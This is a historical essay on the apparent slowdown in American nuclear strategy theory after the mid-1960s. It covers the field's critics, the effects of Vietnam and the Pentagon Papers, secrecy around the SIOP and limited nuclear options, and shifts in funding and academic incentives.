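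The prisoner's dilemma, shown here with invented payoffs, illustrates his argument. Two countries each decide whether to arm. If both disarm, each gets 5, and if both arm, each gets −5. If only one arms, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. Whatever the other side does, a country does better by arming, since 10 is more than 5 and −5 is more than −10. So two governments that reason this way will both arm, and each ends up 10 points worse off than if both had disarmed.

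Rapoport concluded that governments had to ask what both sides ought to do, because asking more cleverly what was best for their own side offered no way out. He thought strategic training made people worse at asking this, writing that "one cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls."

The strategists could answer part of Rapoport's criticism. Schelling and Halperin had also started from the interests that enemies share, and a country with a secure second-strike force has much less to lose if the other side cheats on an agreement, because it can still retaliate. But this does not answer Rapoport's moral objection, because a threat to kill tens of millions of people may be wrong even if it works.

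The political scientist Philip Green accused the strategists of presenting political preferences as science, first in a *Dissent* article, *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, and then at greater length in his 1966 book *Deadly Logic*. In the article he complained that Kahn's figures for the dead in a "likely" nuclear attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million, with no clear reason for choosing one over another. Kahn had also admitted that his study of civil defense did not examine how the effects of an attack would interact. This was a serious gap, since people who could survive either radiation or hunger might not survive both.

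Green was more respectful of Schelling, but he doubted that Schelling's experiments applied to the Cold War. In one of them, two people separately divided $100 into two piles, and they kept the money only if their divisions matched. People often matched without communicating, because an equal split was the obvious choice. Schelling thought hostile governments might similarly settle on obvious limits, such as using no nuclear weapons. Green objected that the stakes were tiny or imaginary and that the participants shared a culture. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had run similar experiments in which he made the volunteers hostile to each other, and his tentative conclusions were the opposite of Schelling's.

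Vietnam later gave Schelling some support on this point. The United States lost the war without using nuclear weapons, though it had other reasons for restraint, and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons.

Green also argued that the appearance of expertise harmed democracy. Apart from secret material, he wrote, nothing in the debate over strategy was beyond "any competent intellectual". Secret material mattered more than he allowed, since even a physicist like Blackett had misjudged the hydrogen bomb without it. But Green was right that no secret document could show which risks were worth taking.

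One of his warnings fits Vietnam well, though he was thinking mainly of nuclear war. He wrote that officials will usually find it rational to take any military step that promises an immediate gain, and that a series of such steps can end in disaster.

These critics did not drive the strategists out of the universities. Betts notes that Ohio State's Mershon Center, which paid for mainstream research on security, supported Green's work too. But the critics had already made most of the case against the strategists' methods, and the war gave many more people a reason to listen.

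### Did the bombing refute Schelling?

In April 1967 a review of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* in The New York Review of Books applied the criticism directly to the war. The book distinguishes deterrence from "compellence", the use of threats or force to make an enemy do something. The bombing of North Vietnam was supposed to work by compellence. The United States would inflict pain and threaten more until Hanoi decided that the war was not worth the damage.

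The reviewer pointed out that Hanoi had not given in, and that even if it did, the guerrilla war in the South might continue because it was largely a civil war. The reviewer also blamed the strategists for making intervention look safe. They had divided escalation into carefully separated steps, which, in the reviewer's view, may have led officials to believe that they could fight in Vietnam without seriously risking a war with the Soviet Union or China.

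The last charge is doubtful. The United States had fought a limited war in Korea, against Chinese troops, before most of the theorists wrote about limited war. As Betts notes, they based their theories mostly on Korea and the defense of NATO. Officials in 1965 could have drawn the same lesson from Korea without reading any theory.

The charge against compellence is more serious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Hanoi valued unifying the country at 100 and expected the bombing to cost it 40. Refusing to give in was then rational, and Schelling's theory would predict it. A defender can therefore say that the theory was sound and that Washington misjudged how much Hanoi cared. But the theory is then much less useful, because a president needs to know before the bombing starts whether the enemy values its goal at 100 or 30.

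Strategists had met the same weakness over Berlin, where they could not say how much each side was willing to risk. Vietnam made it much harder to ignore. But the failure to coerce North Vietnam had little bearing on second-strike capability, which depended on whether missiles would survive a Soviet attack.

### Wohlstetter's wrong lessons

In *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968), Wohlstetter warned that the lessons people drew from Vietnam might do more harm than the war itself. He wrote it for a conference in Chicago that June, as a comment on a paper by Richard Barnet of the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank. Barnet blamed the war on the structure of the national security bureaucracy.

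Wohlstetter's example of a wrong lesson was one drawn from the Korean War. American advisers in the 1950s expected another conventional invasion from the North, so they put most of their effort into organizing about 140,000 South Vietnamese soldiers into large regular divisions. According to Wohlstetter, this gave the commanders independent political power, increased the danger of coups, and made President Diem more suspicious and less willing to delegate.

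He feared that Americans would now conclude that they should defend only their own territory, with a navy and intercontinental missiles. He called this a "SAC-SDS position", after the Strategic Air Command and the radical group Students for a Democratic Society. It would leave the country with much the same choice as massive retaliation had, between nuclear war and doing nothing.

Wohlstetter said that he disagreed with American policy in Vietnam, and he rejected "escalation" as a way to think about the war. Officials and their critics were both arguing over whether to do more or less, but he wanted them to ask what the force was for. The United States had tried to hunt down guerrillas and regular units. It could instead have tried, slowly and with fewer troops, to help build a government that protected its people.

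Wohlstetter called American policy in Vietnam "mini-brute force." Each time commanders asked for more troops or fewer restrictions, the government gave them part of what they wanted without changing the objective. It used much less than massive force to pursue an aim that only massive force could achieve, if anything could.

If Wohlstetter was right, gradual escalation could have happened without the strategists' theories. A president who repeatedly compromises between his generals and his doubters will raise the pressure step by step, even if he has never heard of Kahn's escalation ladder. But Wohlstetter had an interest in this conclusion, because it shifted the blame from strategists like him to officials.

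Hedley Bull took up the wider complaints a month later in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). Bull, an Australian scholar who had directed arms control research at the British Foreign Office, wrote that critics had questioned the strategists' methods, usefulness and even integrity. He found some of the attacks too "scurrilous" to deserve a reply, but thought others raised important issues.

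Bull also explains why the profession would never be secure. In a passage that Betts quotes, he compares strategists with doctors, architects and economists, whose value people generally accept. Nearly everyone wants a doctor's patient to recover, but people disagree about what a state should do with its military force, so they will also disagree about the worth of experts who advise on using it. On this view, Vietnam made a permanent problem worse for the strategists.

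### Brodie turns on the economists

In 1949 Brodie urged strategists to learn from economics, but he later became one of the best-known critics from inside the field. The change came fairly late, and he was still defending the mathematical approach in September 1964, to judge by a letter in worldview's *Morals and Strategy*. The letter-writer protested that Brodie had used him as an example of intellectuals who disdained such methods while enjoying the security those methods helped to provide.

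Brodie left RAND for the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1966, and published "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1971–72. Betts draws on this article and other sources to describe Brodie's criticisms of the economists. Brodie thought they had applied useful tools to questions the tools could not answer. He was appalled by the "astonishing lack of political sense" among economists who had become leading strategists, and by how little diplomatic and military history they knew. He thought people trained in a highly developed science tended to look down on other fields.

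An economist can compare two bombers that do the same job because the job has already been decided. In Vietnam the important questions were whether the aim was worth the lives and money it would take, and whether any government in Saigon could win enough support to survive. A history of the French defeat in Indochina would have helped more with these questions than cost analysis.

Brodie's criticism is awkward in light of his own record. His 1966 book *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* had suggested in a footnote that an "imaginative use of special types of nuclear weapons" might have done much to defeat the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas in the South. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books could hardly believe that he meant it. Brodie made this suggestion despite being a political scientist who knew a great deal of history, while Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematics, asked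 about political aims.

Brodie also had personal reasons to dislike some of these colleagues. Johnson (2008), in *Review of Alex Abella's Soldiers of Reason*, says that Brodie had always resented Wohlstetter's influence and encouraged the anger that led Collbohm to fire Wohlstetter in 1963. That does not make Brodie's argument wrong, and some of the economists had made similar points. Betts notes that Hitch foresaw the problem in 1960, before he took over the defense budget. In 1968, Schlesinger was complaining about the neglect of history.

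The British strategist Colin Gray published "What RAND Hath Wrought" in the same journal in the fall of 1971. He objected that civilian strategists had applied their theories to parts of the world whose politics they did not understand. He kept returning to this theme. Keith Payne, a longtime colleague, quotes his later attack on American "machine-mindedness" in a roundtable introduced by Heuser (2020), *Remembering Colin Gray*. Gray meant the habit of treating political conflicts as problems of management and engineering.

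Gray and Brodie, unlike Rapoport and Green, wanted better strategists. In 1982 Gray divided the field's critics into friendly and unfriendly, and put Rapoport and Green among the unfriendly. The friendly critics may have had more effect on how strategists worked, because strategists could follow their advice. They recommended history and the study of particular countries, and the better work of the 1970s and 1980s went roughly in that direction. That work produced evidence more often than new concepts, so the reaction to Vietnam may have changed what kind of research people admired as well as how much research they did.

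### Were they as influential as everyone thought?

The historian Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the strategists had far less influence than they or their critics believed. In his account, officials made decisions mostly for political reasons and used the strategists' ideas to explain or justify those decisions.

There is a good case that RAND's nuclear strategists bore little responsibility for Vietnam. In his paper, Barnet named the officials he would have fired over the war: Dean Rusk, Walt Rostow, Maxwell Taylor, William Bundy and McNamara. None of them was one of RAND's nuclear strategists, though Rostow was an academic economist and McNamara employed several of RAND's people. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* came out in 1966, a year after the bombing began, though his earlier work was already available and his friend John McNaughton was a senior Pentagon official.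 But the journalist Fred Kaplan reports that when McNaughton asked Schelling in 1964 what bombing could make North Vietnam do, the two men could not find a convincing answer.

Johnson takes the opposite view and says that RAND conceived the strategy of escalating bombing. He was an expert on East Asia who consulted for RAND from 1967, and he is openly hostile to RAND. His review offers little evidence for this claim. He is more persuasive when he says that RAND lacked people who knew foreign languages and societies well. He also criticizes it for advising the United States to support military rule in poor countries.

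Kuklick's argument is weaker for nuclear forces. Enthoven's calculations helped McNamara turn down billions of dollars' worth of weapons, even if Congress had as much to do with the final number of missiles. The strategists influenced what the Pentagon bought, but probably had much less influence over the decision to fight in Vietnam.

This distinction did little to protect the civilian strategists' reputation. They had willingly accepted credit for making deterrence safer, and newspapers had described them as the men behind American strategy. When the strategy failed in Vietnam, few people outside the field would check which office had proposed the bombing.

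*The Best and the Brainiest* (1973), a short piece in the literary journal *Partisan Review*, shows how widespread the scorn became. It dismissed most of Kennedy's and Johnson's brain trust as academic "experts" with little range of political thought, and said that no sharp, independent thinkers seemed to have advised on foreign policy.

### Counterinsurgency and the campus

Vietnam could also have slowed nuclear theory by giving strategists other work. This explanation fits the dates better than their loss of reputation does, because the shift toward counterinsurgency began after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, well before the war went badly.

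In the early 1960s Daniel Ellsberg was one of the theorists of nuclear choice whom Green attacked, and in 1965 he went to Vietnam for the government. The program of the Institute for Strategic Studies' *10th annual conference* (1968) lists him in the committee on force and internal order, which discussed revolutionary war. Wohlstetter chaired the committee on how to study strategy.

But Betts treats nuclear theory and counterinsurgency as largely separate. Professional analysts mostly wrote case studies of guerrilla wars, while the theories came from people who had fought in them, such as Mao Zedong, Che Guevara, and French and British veterans of colonial wars. A nuclear strategist had no great advantage in this field. Many of the people working on Vietnam were never likely to write about deterrence, so their work on the war took little away from nuclear strategy. Losing someone like Ellsberg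 could matter more, because only a few dozen people had produced most of the nuclear theory.

The separation between nuclear and counterinsurgency theory is also a partial defense of the nuclear theorists, because failure in Vietnam did not test the theory of a stable nuclear balance. Betts writes that nonspecialists took Vietnam as the test of counterinsurgency theory and ignored the campaigns that had succeeded in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. But he concedes to the critics that the field, which had justified itself as useful, had given most of its attention to the least likely kind of war and came late to the most likely kind.

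Campus hostility came later and was sometimes violent. In October 1970 a bomb exploded at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, where Schelling, Kissinger and Samuel Huntington had all been on the faculty. Betts says Vietnam "poisoned the academic well" and treats this as one reason for the lull in university research on military affairs.

Hostility over Vietnam is unlikely to have stopped established scholars from having ideas in 1965 or 1966. Schelling had tenure, Kahn ran his own institute, and both could publish whatever they liked. Hostility was more likely to affect a student choosing a subject in 1969, so it may have added to the later shortage of young scholars. Arms control research survived, which suggests that students and professors would still study nuclear weapons if the purpose was to limit them.

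The strategists also kept their standing among officials. At the institute's conference in Oxford in September 1968, Schelling spoke on the uses of force and Kahn on the strategies of the future. Rowen joined a panel on how strategic studies influenced policy, alongside Denis Healey, the British defense secretary, who also gave a reception for the guests. The program reflected the criticism of the strategists, with a lecture on the ethics of modern strategy and a paper by Robert Osgood called "The Reappraisal of Limited War".

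### The Pentagon Papers

McNamara commissioned a secret history of the war in 1967, and RAND held copies. Ellsberg, who had worked on the study, copied it while he was at RAND and gave it to the press after he left. *The New York Times* began publishing it in June 1971.

The leak was especially damaging to RAND because its access to military plans depended on trust. The Pentagon then tightened its control over the secret documents RAND held. Johnson writes that the scandal forced Rowen to resign as president, though he had not leaked anything.

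The Pentagon Papers leak in 1971 came about six years after new concepts became rare, so it cannot have caused the slowdown. It could have made a recovery at RAND less likely, by making managers more cautious and by removing RAND's president, who had helped write the study of bomber bases. But the government did not stop trusting RAND's strategists. In 1973, Richard Nixon made one of them, James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense.

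## Did secrecy hold back new work, or only hide it?

The government tightened security at RAND after the Pentagon Papers leaked, but most scholars had never had access to the government's main nuclear secrets. Secrecy may have slowed new work by denying scholars the facts they needed for new theory, or it may have only hidden new theory that insiders kept producing in classified documents.

Secrecy was also tight in the late 1940s and 1950s, when theory flourished, so a lack of facts may not explain the later slowdown. President Truman would not tell even his own military planners how many atomic bombs the country had. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) reports that several of their war plans therefore targeted far more installations than the country had bombs to destroy. From 1957 to 1963, a committee of the National Security Council wrote annual studies of nuclear war. The government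 has never released a complete one, according to *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*, published by the National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents.

The early strategists were able to work despite secrecy partly because many had clearances through RAND, and partly because their main ideas depended on few facts. Walt calls the scholarship of the golden age "data-free". Schelling, for example, could explain the reciprocal fear of surprise attack without knowing where any missiles were.

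A more careful version of the argument is that secrecy held back new work after the mid-1960s because strategists had already made most of the simple deductions, and further progress needed facts that only insiders had. The experience of the 1950s does not refute this version.

### What outsiders could not see

The secrets included the war plans, target lists, the weapons assigned to each target, bomber and missile routes, much of the data on how well weapons worked, and most intelligence on Soviet forces. Someone with a clearance still needed a reason to see a particular document. In March 1970 Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, flew to the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command to learn about the SIOP, the nuclear war plan. The command's chief reported that the briefers had deliberately kept "certain aspects of the SIOP" from Kissinger, according to *The Nixon Administration,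 the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr 2005).

An outsider could still do a good deal. McNamara's annual statements and the hearings in Congress gave the size of American forces, and an institute in London published estimates for other countries. Anyone could use these to argue about which forces made war more likely. But they did not show how the United States would use its weapons. Under the plan that Nixon inherited, a president had five main options, for which Burr gives the numbers in 1971:

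| Attack option | Weapons | Installations attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive, against nuclear forces outside cities | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive, against nuclear and conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive, against all of these plus nuclear forces in cities and urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory, against nuclear and conventional forces outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |
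| Retaliatory, against all targets | 4,000 | 6,400 |

A preemptive attack is one launched on warning that the enemy is about to strike. One weapon could sometimes destroy several installations because they were close together.

The smallest options used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. Schelling had described war as a kind of bargaining, but a president who wanted to bargain would have had to start by using about 3,200 nuclear weapons. He could spare some targets, such as the command centers in Moscow or all of China, but the attack would still have been enormous. The equipment also made small attacks difficult. Reprogramming the Minuteman force reportedly took 36 hours until a new system cut the time to 25 minutes. A secret Pentagon study ordered in 1969 found that American command centers were not capable and survivable enough to run a limited nuclear war.

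A theorist who knew these facts in 1966 might have written less about which limited strike a president should choose and more about whether the government could carry one out.

### The targets behind assured destruction

Secrecy also misled people about American strategy. Payne (2023) notes that McNamara presented assured destruction to Congress and the public, but said less openly that the United States would not necessarily use its weapons that way in a war. According to Njolstad, the war plans stayed essentially the same from 1962 to 1968, and in 1968 the United States aimed only 7 percent of its intercontinental missiles at cities and other non-military targets. That figure excludes bombers and submarines.

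McNamara had a practical reason to leave the plans alone. McGeorge Bundy later wrote that McNamara found it much easier to control the purchase of weapons if he did not also challenge how the Strategic Air Command aimed them.

Historians learned this slowly. Rosenberg wrote in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that newly available documents from the 1940s and 1950s were beginning to change historians' accounts of American military policy. In 1987, almost 26 years after Kennedy was briefed on the first SIOP, Scott Sagan published the text of the briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961). The briefing's opening sentence describes an attack on targets in the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", so a war over Berlin could have meant bombing China as well.

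Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar, described the order of targets in the revised plan that followed, SIOP-63: Soviet nuclear forces, other military forces away from cities, forces near cities, command centers, and finally, if necessary, the cities and their industry. This was a counterforce plan, but even its most selective option would have killed tens of millions of people, because so many lived near military targets. As late as 1986, when Ball and Richelson tried to explain the war plans in *Strategic Nuclear Targeting*, most Americans still knew little about them.

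Walt credits these scholars and others with showing that American strategy had always leaned strongly toward counterforce. He adds that their work strengthened the case that a limited nuclear exchange would be difficult or impossible to control.

The gap between the public standard and the secret plan may have slowed theory directly. Njolstad argues that assured destruction unintentionally ended serious strategic debate in the United States for almost a decade, because a stable stalemate left strategists with hardly anything to do. But assured destruction was only the standard for buying weapons. The plan for using them, the SIOP, was secret, and outsiders who confused the two had reason to think the argument over counterforce was finished. Even insiders could misunderstand the relationship. In 1970 Melvin Laird, Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, doubted that some of the president's advisers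 understood how the SIOP's objectives related to the standards for sizing the force.

Still, outsiders did not always need secret documents. Aaron Friedberg was a doctoral student at Harvard in 1980, when he published one of the studies that Walt cites. His references include annual defense reports, congressional hearings and newspaper stories. Some of this material did not exist in the 1960s, but he shows how much a patient reader could learn without a clearance.

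### The release of data in the 1970s

If a lack of facts was holding back new concepts, more new concepts should have appeared once the facts came out. Vietnam and Watergate produced a general campaign against government secrecy. By the mid-1970s, scholars could get authoritative data from the Congressional Budget Office, the Office of Technology Assessment, congressional hearings and fuller annual reports from the Pentagon. Private organizations such as Brookings published their own analyses from this material. Some publications contained errors and biases, but other analysts could now find and correct them.

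Walt calls better access a "necessary condition" for the growth of the field, and he is surely right about the kind of work he describes. Civilians could now simulate a missile exchange step by step, whereas earlier outsiders had often just compared the two arsenals, and they could argue with the Pentagon about the MX missile on roughly equal terms. But new information changed the theory itself mainly in research on command and control. Elsewhere, it mostly led to better answers to questions people had been asking since the 1950s.

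This test is imperfect because the war plans themselves stayed classified. The National Security Archive (2007) noted that the government had never declassified any SIOP. Officials have even reclassified documents about the plan after releasing them. Money and public interest also returned to the field at about the same time as the data, so it is hard to say how much of the new work was due to better access. But money, interest and data should all have encouraged new theory, and few basic concepts appeared. This suggests that secrecy had mainly been holding back evidence.

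### Limited options in secret

Insiders were meanwhile working on a question that public debate had largely dropped. In the late 1960s RAND and the Air Force began a series of studies called NU-OPTS, on using a few nuclear weapons selectively instead of carrying out the SIOP. General Richard Yudkin made the case for them in a secret speech at Los Alamos in September 1969. He thought the option of a small strike would make American promises more believable in places where national survival was not at stake. He conceded that once either side had used a nuclear weapon, the pressure to launch everything would grow, but he believed the pressure against doing so would remain stronger in both Moscow and Washington.

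Kissinger wanted such options too, though it is unclear whether he knew of the studies. He and Nixon had heard a briefing on the SIOP within days of taking office, and Kissinger came to call the plan the "horror strategy". He had trouble getting alternatives from the Pentagon. Burr explains in *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought small attacks were dangerous. Their objection was serious and followed from the logic of surprise attack. If the United States struck only a few Soviet missile bases, Soviet commanders might fire their other vulnerable weapons before a second American strike could destroy them. Their attack could in turn destroy American forces that the rest of the SIOP depended on.

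Laird set up a panel on targeting in early 1972 under John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. He did so partly because of pressure from the White House and partly because thousands of warheads would need new targets. The United States had built missiles with several warheads in part to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, and it was about to sign a treaty limiting those defenses.

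The Foster Panel proposed a range of attacks. Limited options would use a few weapons to win a local advantage or to signal the danger of a wider war. Selective and regional options might strike, for example, the Soviet forces threatening NATO. The major options were essentially the old SIOP attacks under a new name. If a war could not be stopped early, the United States would try to destroy the political, economic and military resources the Soviet Union would need to recover as a great power. Burr suggests that this aim may have been partly a way to use the extra warheads.

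A wider government review in 1973, also led by Foster, endorsed the approach but found "no guarantee that escalation can be controlled". Some members pointed out that attacks on industry and political leaders would still kill a great many civilians, so the new policy might not differ much from assured destruction. That December Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's closest advisers, sent him a State Department dissent, which raised the question of what would happen if the Soviets accepted the American rules and proved better at trading small nuclear strikes. Kissinger called it a "good paper" and went ahead with the policy.

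On January 17, 1974, Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which ordered planners to prepare limited nuclear options. James Schlesinger, now Secretary of Defense, had described parts of the policy to reporters a week earlier, and the policy became known as the Schlesinger doctrine. In his annual report that March, he said the country needed choices "other than suicide or surrender" (quoted in *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006).

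In a tribute to Foster, Payne and Costlow (2023) write that these decisions set a direction that every later administration accepted. The early results were less impressive. By mid-1975 Kissinger was complaining that the military still could not produce the plan he wanted, and the new SIOP of 1976 again consisted mainly of large attacks. Later plans did include options with as few as two weapons.

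### How much of this was new theory?

Most of the reasoning behind NSDM-242 was familiar. Njolstad says its limited options more or less repeated the Kennedy administration's position of 1961 to 1963. He considers one addition revolutionary. The United States would deliberately spare some valuable targets, so that the threat to destroy them later would give Soviet leaders a reason to stop fighting. But McNamara's early strategy had also tried to preserve control on both sides so that they could negotiate an end to the war, and the old SIOP already allowed a president to spare Moscow's command centers. The new policy developed this idea much further and required planners to apply it.

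Access to secrets did not solve the underlying problem either. In 1973 the head of the Strategic Air Command doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?* describes a memo from the next year in which Kissinger worried that a timid attack might only convince the enemy to keep fighting or to answer in kind. An attack therefore had to be small enough to look limited and large enough to matter, and there may have been no size that met both conditions. The CIA's study of likely Soviet reactions, finished in August 1974, could not settle the matter, because even Americans with access to secrets did not know how Soviet leaders would behave in a nuclear war.

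A better candidate for new theory is the work Schlesinger and Andrew Marshall did at RAND in the 1960s. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer 2024) describes how they came to see the arms race as a long competition in which each side's habits mattered. The Soviet Union had suffered a devastating invasion in 1941, and its air defense force was a separate service with great influence. The Soviets kept spending heavily on bomber defenses even as missiles made those defenses less useful. Schlesinger and Marshall thought the United States should choose weapons that would push the Soviets into more spending of this kind, whereas McNamara held back some new weapons because he expected the Soviets to match them.

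Suppose, to use invented numbers, that spending a billion dollars on low-flying bombers would lead the Soviet Union to spend three billion on air defense. The United States would gain even if the bombers never flew in a war, because the Soviets would have less money for missiles. Kent had also compared what each side would have to spend, but he assumed that the Soviets would respond in the most effective way. They often didn't, and Marshall and Schlesinger planned to exploit that.

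This was a real addition to nuclear strategy, made after new thinking had supposedly ended. But a bomber or missile that frightens Soviet leaders into spending more may also frighten them into firing first. The Soviets were also not always slow to respond in important areas. They overtook the United States in land-based missiles in 1969 and had 1,572 intercontinental missiles by 1975. Balzer, who wants American planners to revive the approach, attributes the earlier delay to poor Soviet technology as well as habit.

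Few people outside the government knew much about Marshall. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015), a sympathetic study of Marshall's early career, finds that he had formed most of his main ideas before he left RAND for Washington in the early 1970s. Its foreword adds that much of his advice to the CIA in the 1960s is still secret. Anyone who judges the period by its published books will therefore miss some of its best work, though some of the RAND papers may have been more obscure than secret.

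The limited options became public much sooner. In June 1974, about five years after Yudkin's speech, Muskie told the Senate in *Counterforce Strategy* (1974) that Schlesinger had helped to start a national debate. RAND's work on vulnerable bombers had taken about four years to reach the public in the 1950s, so classification delayed the newer ideas only a little longer. A delay of that length could make the late 1960s look less productive than they were, but it cannot explain why so few new concepts had appeared in public by the 1980s.

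Some important work may still be hidden, since the Pentagon had not released even the Foster Panel's report by 2005. But a large body of secret theory would probably have shown up in later policy, which mostly refined existing strategy. When Jimmy Carter signed a new directive on nuclear targeting in 1980, his Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, said that it was not "a radical departure" from the strategy of the previous decade.

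## How did funding, demand and academic careers change?

Officials working in secret mostly refined ideas they already had, so new ideas in any large number had to come from people who could publish. By the 1970s most of those people worked at universities. They needed outside money, students who wanted to study war, and departments that would later hire those students. All three became harder to find in the late 1960s.

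### Military money on campus

Universities had never been entirely comfortable with this work. In 1951 Yale's president objected to the policy-relevant research at its Center of International Studies. The center moved to Princeton with help from the Rockefeller Foundation, and many of the Yale professors went with it.

A much bigger quarrel began in 1965 over Project Camelot, an Army-funded study of revolutions run by a research office at American University. The Army planned to spend up to $6 million over several years on a model that would show when a country was close to internal war and what its government could do about it. An anthropologist working as a consultant approached scholars in Chile without telling them that the Army was paying. They found out, Chilean politicians and newspapers protested, and McNamara canceled the project that July, before most of the research had begun.

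It is probably a coincidence that Camelot collapsed in the same year the golden age is usually said to have ended. The project was about revolutions in poor countries, so canceling it took no money from anyone working on deterrence. The affair did make many social scientists more suspicious of the Pentagon as a sponsor.

In 1969, Congress passed an amendment, named after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." Congress loosened the wording a year later.

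A study of how to deter the Soviet Union would easily have passed the amendment's test, but abstract mathematics was more likely to fail it. The Office of Naval Research had supported game theory at Princeton since the 1940s, and a theorem about bargaining might have no military use for twenty years, if ever. The amendment may have discouraged some of the basic research that strategists needed, but it came roughly four years too late to explain why new concepts had become rare.

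The government also kept buying strategic analysis. Walt describes a large network of consultants and think tanks supported by the Defense Department or its contractors, and says much of their work should be treated as propaganda. McGeorge Bundy, who ran the Ford Foundation after leaving the White House, complained in 1984 that government agencies did not always reward findings they disliked. A young strategist could still make a living in the 1970s, but much of the work came from clients who wanted help with a particular weapon or budget.

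### Less fear of war

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union began to improve after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963 the two governments set up a hotline and, with Britain, signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The start of this thaw fits a slowdown around 1965 much better than détente itself, which is usually dated to the 1970s, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first treaties limiting nuclear arms.

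Betts believes that academic interest in war rises and falls with the danger of it. If he is right, the thaw helps explain the slowdown. A scholar choosing a subject in 1958 had the first Soviet satellite and a crisis over Berlin to think about. By 1967 a Soviet attack must have seemed less likely, and Vietnam was a more urgent problem. Schelling and Kahn kept writing, but they had been working on the subject for years and did not need a new scare to hold their interest.

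Détente later shifted demand toward specialists who could help negotiators compare unlike weapons and judge whether the United States would detect Soviet cheating. This demand kept arms control research going, but the work was mostly applied. Meanwhile, some of the most inventive theorists of international relations, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, were writing about economic interdependence and questioning how useful military force still was.

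### The students who did not become professors

Wohlstetter and Kaufmann trained few students, and most of them became consultants or officials, who can apply deterrence theory for decades without training anyone to improve it. That left fewer teachers for the next group of students, so the shortage got worse over time.

The students had good reasons to leave for Washington, where they would have access to secret information and a chance to affect decisions. In a university department in 1970, they might face suspicious colleagues and a slow route to tenure. Returning to a university after working in government was also risky. According to The National Interest, academics who entered government could become pariahs on campus if a war ended badly.

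Young scholars also had few places to publish. Before 1976, refereed articles on security appeared mainly in *World Politics*, *International Studies Quarterly* and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which all gave much of their space to other subjects. *Foreign Affairs* had many more readers, but it more often printed undocumented opinion articles by officials and journalists, and such articles did little to help a scholar get tenure. Walt thinks the lack of specialist journals may have helped isolate the field from the rest of the university.

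The shortage of journals did not matter much in the golden age, because RAND's analysts did not come up for tenure and made their reputations with briefings and internal reports. It became a problem only when the field came to depend on assistant professors, who needed published articles to get tenure.

Economists also left the field, and political science became its main academic home. Economists could apply the same tools to health care or poverty, where there was plenty of data and, after the mid-1960s, a good deal of federal money. Economics departments had little reason to hire someone to study nuclear war.

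The economists left just as Harsanyi's new method became available, and few of the political scientists who replaced them knew enough mathematics to use it. This probably explains much of the twenty-year delay before theorists applied the method widely to deterrence.

Economists were still doing important work on security just before this. In 1966 Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser published a mathematical theory of alliances. If an American force deters an attack on the whole of NATO, a small ally is protected whether or not it pays, so the largest member tends to pay more than its share. Walt ranks this with Schelling's work as formal theory that had a broad and lasting influence. He is much less impressed by the mathematical models of the 1980s, which he thinks relied on increasingly unrealistic assumptions and were often impossible to test.

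A new generation of scholars eventually entered the field. Since 1982 Ohio State's Mershon Center has given a prize for the best first book on national security. By 1991 the winners included four university professors and two others whose books were based on their PhD dissertations. One of those two was Bruce Blair, whose study of nuclear command and control was among the most original work of the decade. Walt, who praises the field's recovery, was one of the four professors, so he may not be a neutral judge of it.

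### What political science rewarded

A new generation of political scientists would not necessarily write about nuclear strategy, because they also had to impress their departments. Desch thinks this explains much of the decline in useful research on national security. In *Early Cold War Research and the Enduring Relevance Question*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, he traces the problem to the late 1940s. In 1948 the Harvard sociologist Talcott Parsons wrote a long report for the council on what social science should become. Parsons measured a field's scientific standing by its theory. He expected practical people to find the early theories unrealistic, and he did not want the best researchers diverted into policy work. The council's reviewers were not persuaded and never approved the report for publication, but scholars who shared Parsons's views went on to remake several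 disciplines.

Not all of them wanted to abandon policy. The political scientist Gabriel Almond believed that more rigorous research would also be more useful to governments. As chairman of a council committee, he helped replace the close study of particular regions with general theories of political development. Desch thinks the results were worse for policymakers, who had learned a great deal from regional experts during the Second World War. He cites a survey of almost a thousand articles in leading political science journals between 1959 and 1969, which found that only 6 percent analyzed policy and only one article touched on Vietnam.

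Desch (2015), in *Technique Trumps Relevance*, adds that the most useful research on national security has usually crossed disciplines, while departments hire and promote within their own. This conflict tends to be suppressed during wars and to return in peacetime. In *The “Renaissance of Security” Languished until the Owl of Minerva Flew*, a chapter of his later book, he blames professional incentives as much as ideology for the gap that opened between scholars and policymakers after Vietnam. According to a summary of his talk to NSI (2019), a research company, he also said that specialization can drive intellectual progress, even though it produces narrower work.

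Desch's reviewers disagree about how much of this is true. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, introduces three of them and mostly sides with Desch. Jackson himself had been told for a decade that he was a historian and not a political scientist. In the 1940s, Bernard Brodie's department at Dartmouth similarly told him he belonged in a "department of foreign relations or some such thing."

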